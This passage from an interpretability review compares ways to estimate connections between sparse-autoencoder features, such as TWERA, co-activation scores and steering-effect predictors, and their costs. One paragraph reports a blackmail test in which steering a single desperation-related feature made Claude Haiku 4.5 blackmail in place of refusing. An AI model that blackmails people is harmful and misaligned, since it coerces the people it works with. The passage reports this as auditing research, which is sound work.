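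For a connection between two features, the analogous quantity is the dot product between the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads. With thousands of features in a space of a few thousand dimensions, many of these products are nonzero by accident, including those between features that never fire on the same text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore multiplies by a measure of joint activity. Its components are pieces of weight matrices instead of SAE features, and the score for a pair is

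average of (activity of 1 × activity of 2) × (u₁ · v₂)

where component 1 writes along u₁ and component 2 reads along v₂. The average comes from recorded activations and the dot product from the weights, so the method is partly observational. Both factors have to be large for a high score, which removes many pairs that merely share a topic.

If feature A always suppresses feature B, the two are never active together, so the score is zero and misses the edge. Attribution patching also misses it, because the gradient through B's encoder is zero while B is off. Ablating A and re-encoding the later activations would reveal the edge.

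Anthropic's researchers use a similar combination of weights and co-activation called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution). Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tested whether it helps to predict the effects of steering. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that write to several later layers. Two of the features fire on "green" and promote green-related tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second did not change it. The second feature's strongest connections, as measured by TWERA, were to features for hexadecimal colour codes. Inhibiting it did change the model's answer when the question was about the hex value of green, from 00FF00 to 0000FF.

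They then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group using different descriptions. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
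| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1. There are also only ten groups. If each had four candidates, the average for random rankings could have a standard error of up to 0.12, so even the best score is little more than one standard error better than chance. The post describes its results as preliminary, and it doesn't test the weights and the co-activation statistics separately. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that TWERA can differ considerably from the raw weights and depends on the data set that supplies the co-activations.

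Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a blackmail test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the setup and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model blackmail when used for steering. This is a single case, but auditors have to make this kind of choice between similar features.

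### Predicting how well a feature will steer

The arrangement of the SAE's directions also gives some information about a feature's effects. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues measured how much steering each feature needs for a fixed change in behaviour, then compared this with how many other features point in nearly the same direction and how close the nearest one is. The rank correlation reached −0.546, which suggests that features in crowded regions need less steering. The pattern held for two sizes of Gemma 2 and two sizes of SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was only −0.266, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in ranks. On Qwen3-8B, the geometry predicted whether a feature could steer at all but not how much steering it needed. The relationship also weakened in deep layers.

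Steering with a crowded feature, one whose direction is close to many others, may cause more side effects, probably because it pushes several of those features at once. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models and found that more crowded features in GPT-2 small disturbed more features in a later layer (a rank correlation of 0.47).

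Duan's main aim was to predict two properties of steering a feature from statistics collected beforehand. Stability is how consistently steering the feature shifts the output in the same direction across texts. Spread concerns how many later features change. The predictors included geometry, firing statistics, co-activation and the direct effect on token scores. A regression that did not use activation strength predicted stability for unseen features with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59, depending on the model.

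Duan also tested each family of predictors alone, so this is one of the few direct tests of what co-activation can predict about the effects of interventions. The table gives rank correlations for three of the models. Spread is measured by the effective number of later features that change.

| Model | Stability, geometry | Stability, co-activation | Spread, geometry | Spread, co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
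| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Co-activation barely predicts stability in GPT-2, but it predicts spread better than any other single family of predictors in all three models. That makes sense if features that fire alongside many others also affect many others. The co-activation family contained only two summary statistics, so a full dependence graph might do better.

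Selecting features by these predictions gave modest gains. On new text, the GPT-2 features that Duan's regression predicted would be cleanest had a stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to be worst. They also disturbed 13% fewer later features per unit of effect. In Pythia only stability clearly improved, and in Llama and Gemma only these side effects clearly decreased.

The output score of Arad and colleagues takes a different approach, using one cheap intervention to predict the results of many expensive ones. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while adding ten times the largest feature activation to the chosen feature. Among the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes, they take the one the model now ranks highest and calculate

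(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unsteered run. On a neutral prompt the unsteered value is close to zero, so each feature needs only one short forward pass. A cut-off of 0.01 removes about 60% of features. At a cut-off of 0.9, the number of promoted tokens per steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4.

That last comparison is partly circular, because the score and the outcome both count the same 20 tokens. The benchmark gains in the previous section are better evidence, because that benchmark also measures fluency and whether the text follows instructions. Another limitation is that the score measures the response to very strong steering, so it may miss features that matter at their natural strength.

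### Costs and assumptions compared

| Method | What it requires | Main cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | a model one can edit | one run per feature and prompt | the ablated state is a fair comparison |
| Attribution patching | weights | one backward pass per prompt | the output is nearly linear over the size of the edit |
| Weight-based scores | weights, often with recorded activations | matrix multiplication | direct connections account for most of the effect |
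| PC and IDA | recorded activations | independence tests and regressions | sufficiency, faithfulness and, for IDA, linearity |

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Recording activations takes one forward pass per prompt, and estimating the effect of every ablation takes one forward and one backward pass, so observation saves at most about two-thirds of the computation per prompt. PC's tests would then take months for 16,384 features once they condition on two features at a time. Observation therefore has no real computational advantage for ranking features by their effect on one output. It is also less accurate for this task, as the gap between regression slopes and gradients in the previous section shows.

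### What observational graphs could still add

One backward pass gives the effects of all earlier features on a single target feature, so a graph of edges between features needs a separate pass for every later feature. If 50 features fire at each of 20 tokens, that is 1,000 backward passes per prompt for one layer, or ten million for 10,000 prompts. Recording the activations takes 10,000 forward passes. It would make sense to use the recorded activations to choose candidate pairs, then test only those pairs with gradients or ablations.

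Some evidence supports this use. *Weights Read and Write Features* ranks candidates partly by joint activity and confirms selected ones with attribution patching and changes to the weights. CircuitLasso is also fast, but it missed more than half of the true edges on the synthetic tasks, and a screen must above all avoid dropping true edges. A weaker penalty would keep more candidates but require more tests afterwards. Researchers using any such screen should report what share of the edges found by exhaustive ablation it retains.

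A dependence graph can also summarize which features occur together across a whole data set, whatever the output. Researchers can average attributions over prompts too, but those averages describe effects on a chosen output. The evidence for using graphs this way is stronger for groups of features, such as those that Deng and colleagues confirmed by ablation, than for single edges.

An auditor who has only logs cannot compute gradients or weight-based scores, and so must rely on recorded activations. *Predictable Steering* gives some evidence that these can be useful. It measures how well recorded activations from two contrasting sets of examples separate along a steering direction. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, this measure identified the best layer to steer at for five sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour. It requires labelled examples but no causal graph, and it predicts where steering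 will work, not which features cause one another. For individual features, the comparisons by Guo and colleagues suggest that the auditor could list candidates worth investigating, but would have little basis for stating how much any one of them changes the model's behaviour.
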